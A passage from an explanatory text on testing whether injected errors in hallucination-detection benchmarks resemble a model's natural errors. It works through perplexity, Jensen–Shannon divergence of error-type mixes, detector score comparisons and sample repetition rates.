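Automatic fluency scores are a weaker check. HaluCheck's English texts had an average perplexity of 12.1 with errors and 11.1 without, which the paper treats as a sign that the alterations look natural. But if adding the error raised perplexity slightly in nearly every text, a detector could still identify the altered version in most pairs.

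### Comparing the mix of error types

Each injected error can look realistic even when the mix of error types is wrong. Kasewa and colleagues found that 13% of the learners' errors involved nouns, compared with 43% of those injected with beam search. The evaluator still couldn't distinguish the beam search sentences from real ones. A noun error is not unusual, so the evaluator had no reason to suspect any particular sentence.

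The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two mixes are. Let $p_i$ be the share of natural errors that are of type *i*, $q_i$ the share of injected errors of that type, and $m_i$ the average of the two. Then

$$D_{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

A type with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The divergence is 0 if the mixes are identical and ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) if they have no type in common.

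Suppose a model's natural errors are 50% wrong names, 30% wrong dates and 20% invented details, while the injected errors are 20%, 20% and 60%. The averages are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40, so

$$\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.35} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.25} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.094$$

$$\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i} = 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.35} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.25} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.087$$

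A test set with half of each type of error has a divergence of about 0.09 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69, even though it has three times too many invented details. Kasewa and colleagues' beam-search errors also diverge from the learners' errors by roughly 0.09 nats when sorted by part of speech.

With three error types, two random samples of 50 errors from the same source will diverge by about 0.01 nats on average by chance, so 0.09 would be a real difference. With nine types, the average rises to about 0.04, and a developer needs more labelled errors to tell a bad mix from chance variation.

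Liu and colleagues report how far each model's errors diverge from the real errors in a table of flight records: 7.96 for TableEG, 20.43 for GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning and 41.96 for BART. These figures seem to be in hundredths, since the divergence can't exceed 1 in any common unit. TableEG had trained on other rows of the same table. Its users can also set the proportions of the error types, so its low divergence may partly reflect that setting rather than what the model learned.

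The result also depends on the list of error types. Zhang and colleagues sorted their injected errors and the chatbot's own errors into six categories. By a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, their injected errors were closer to the chatbot's (0.34) than HaluEval's were (0.67). But 31% of the chatbot's errors fell under "none of the above", compared with 5% of the injected ones, so the rewriting seldom produced the kinds of error that were not on the list.

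### Running the same detectors on both

A more direct check is whether detectors score about the same on injected and natural errors. Liu and colleagues did this with three programs that find errors in tabular data. The table shows their F1 scores, weighted by how common each error type is.

| Data | Raha: injected, real | Holistic: injected, real | Horizon: injected, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.53, 0.59 | 0.18, 0.30 |
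| Films | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Companies | 0.96, 0.84 | 0.03, 0.01 | 0.31, 0.25 |
| Marketing survey | 0.59, 0.36 | did not finish | 0.06, 0.08 |

They say the results on injected and real errors closely align across nearly all the data. That's a fair description of the film results, but on the marketing survey Raha scores 23 points higher with injected errors than with real ones. The ranking is more consistent than the scores. The three programs come in the same order on injected and real errors in every row, though Raha leads by so much that this isn't a demanding test.

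HaluCheck compared 14 models' accuracy on its benchmark with their accuracy on collections of natural errors. For English text, the correlation between the two was 0.95, so the benchmark is a good guide to which models are better at spotting factual errors. However, the models ranged from Qwen3 8B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a high correlation is easier to get when abilities differ that much. A high correlation also doesn't show that a model's two accuracies are similar.

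For the actions of AI agents, the correlation was only 0.17. Thirteen of the 14 models scored between 66% and 72% on that part of the benchmark, so there was little difference between them to predict, and the low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that those injected errors are unrealistic.

All these models judged a text by reading it, so the comparison can't show whether HaluCheck would give a fair result for a detector that draws samples.

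### What the target model's samples repeat

An injected error can pass all of these checks and still be far too easy for a sampling-based detector to catch if the target model's samples rarely repeat it.

Suppose every error in a test set, natural or injected, is a year that is wrong by one or two. Because there is only one type of error, the divergence between types is 0, and nobody could tell natural errors from injected ones by reading them. The detector draws ten samples and flags an answer if at least five contradict it. The table shows an imaginary mix of natural errors and a typical result of injecting errors into answers the model knows.

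| Share of samples that repeat the wrong year | Share of natural errors | Share of injected errors | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 0% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | 30% | 0% | 37% |
| 20% | 30% | 0% | 99% |
| 2% | 0% | 100% | nearly 100% |

The detector catches almost all the injected errors but only 0.3 × 37% + 0.3 × 99%, or 41%, of the natural ones.

The Jensen–Shannon formula can reveal this mismatch if the categories are repetition rates instead of error types. No row contains both natural and injected errors, so the divergence is at its maximum, 0.69. Merging the last two rows into a single band would halve it to 0.34, even though the errors haven't changed, so wide bands can hide part of the mismatch.

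No published source seems to propose this check, but it follows from how the detectors compute their scores. For the injected errors, a developer resamples each question and counts the samples that agree with the injected answer, which needs no new labels. Only the natural rates require labels, for a random sample of the model's own answers. The correct answers need the same comparison. Lim and colleagues, for example, used only problems that GPT-5 had solved in all six formats (27 of the first 140 candidates). That is reasonable for a test of human readers, but a sampling-based detector would raise unusually few false alarms on such problems.

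Semantic entropy depends on the content of all the samples, so injected errors can match natural ones in repetition rate and still get different scores. Suppose two of ten samples repeat a wrong answer. The entropy is 0.50 nats if the other eight all give the right answer, and 2.16 nats if those eight all differ from one another. The first case is more likely when someone has injected an error into an answer the model knows, and the second when the model is guessing. A developer testing a question-level score should therefore compare the whole spread of samples, or just the scores, between natural and injected errors.

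Choosing the injected errors more carefully can only partly fix the mismatch. If the right answer is the model's most common one, with probability *c*, then a wrong answer's probability *q* can't be more than *c*. The two also can't add up to more than 1. So

$$2q \le q + c \le 1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad q \le \frac{1}{2}$$

When the model's most common answer is right, an error that replaces it can't appear in more than half of the model's samples on average. In the example, 70% of the natural errors have repetition rates above one half. The only way to include errors like these is to use questions the model usually gets wrong, along with the wrong answers it gives.

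A researcher can inject an error that the model makes by itself and still know exactly where it is. Suppose the target model says in 14 of 15 samples that a certain bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1932. A researcher could write "1931" into an otherwise correct passage about the bridge, making that date the passage's only error. The researcher would then need to measure again how often the model repeats the error, using the prompt for the whole passage, because the model may give a different year, or none, when it writes at length.
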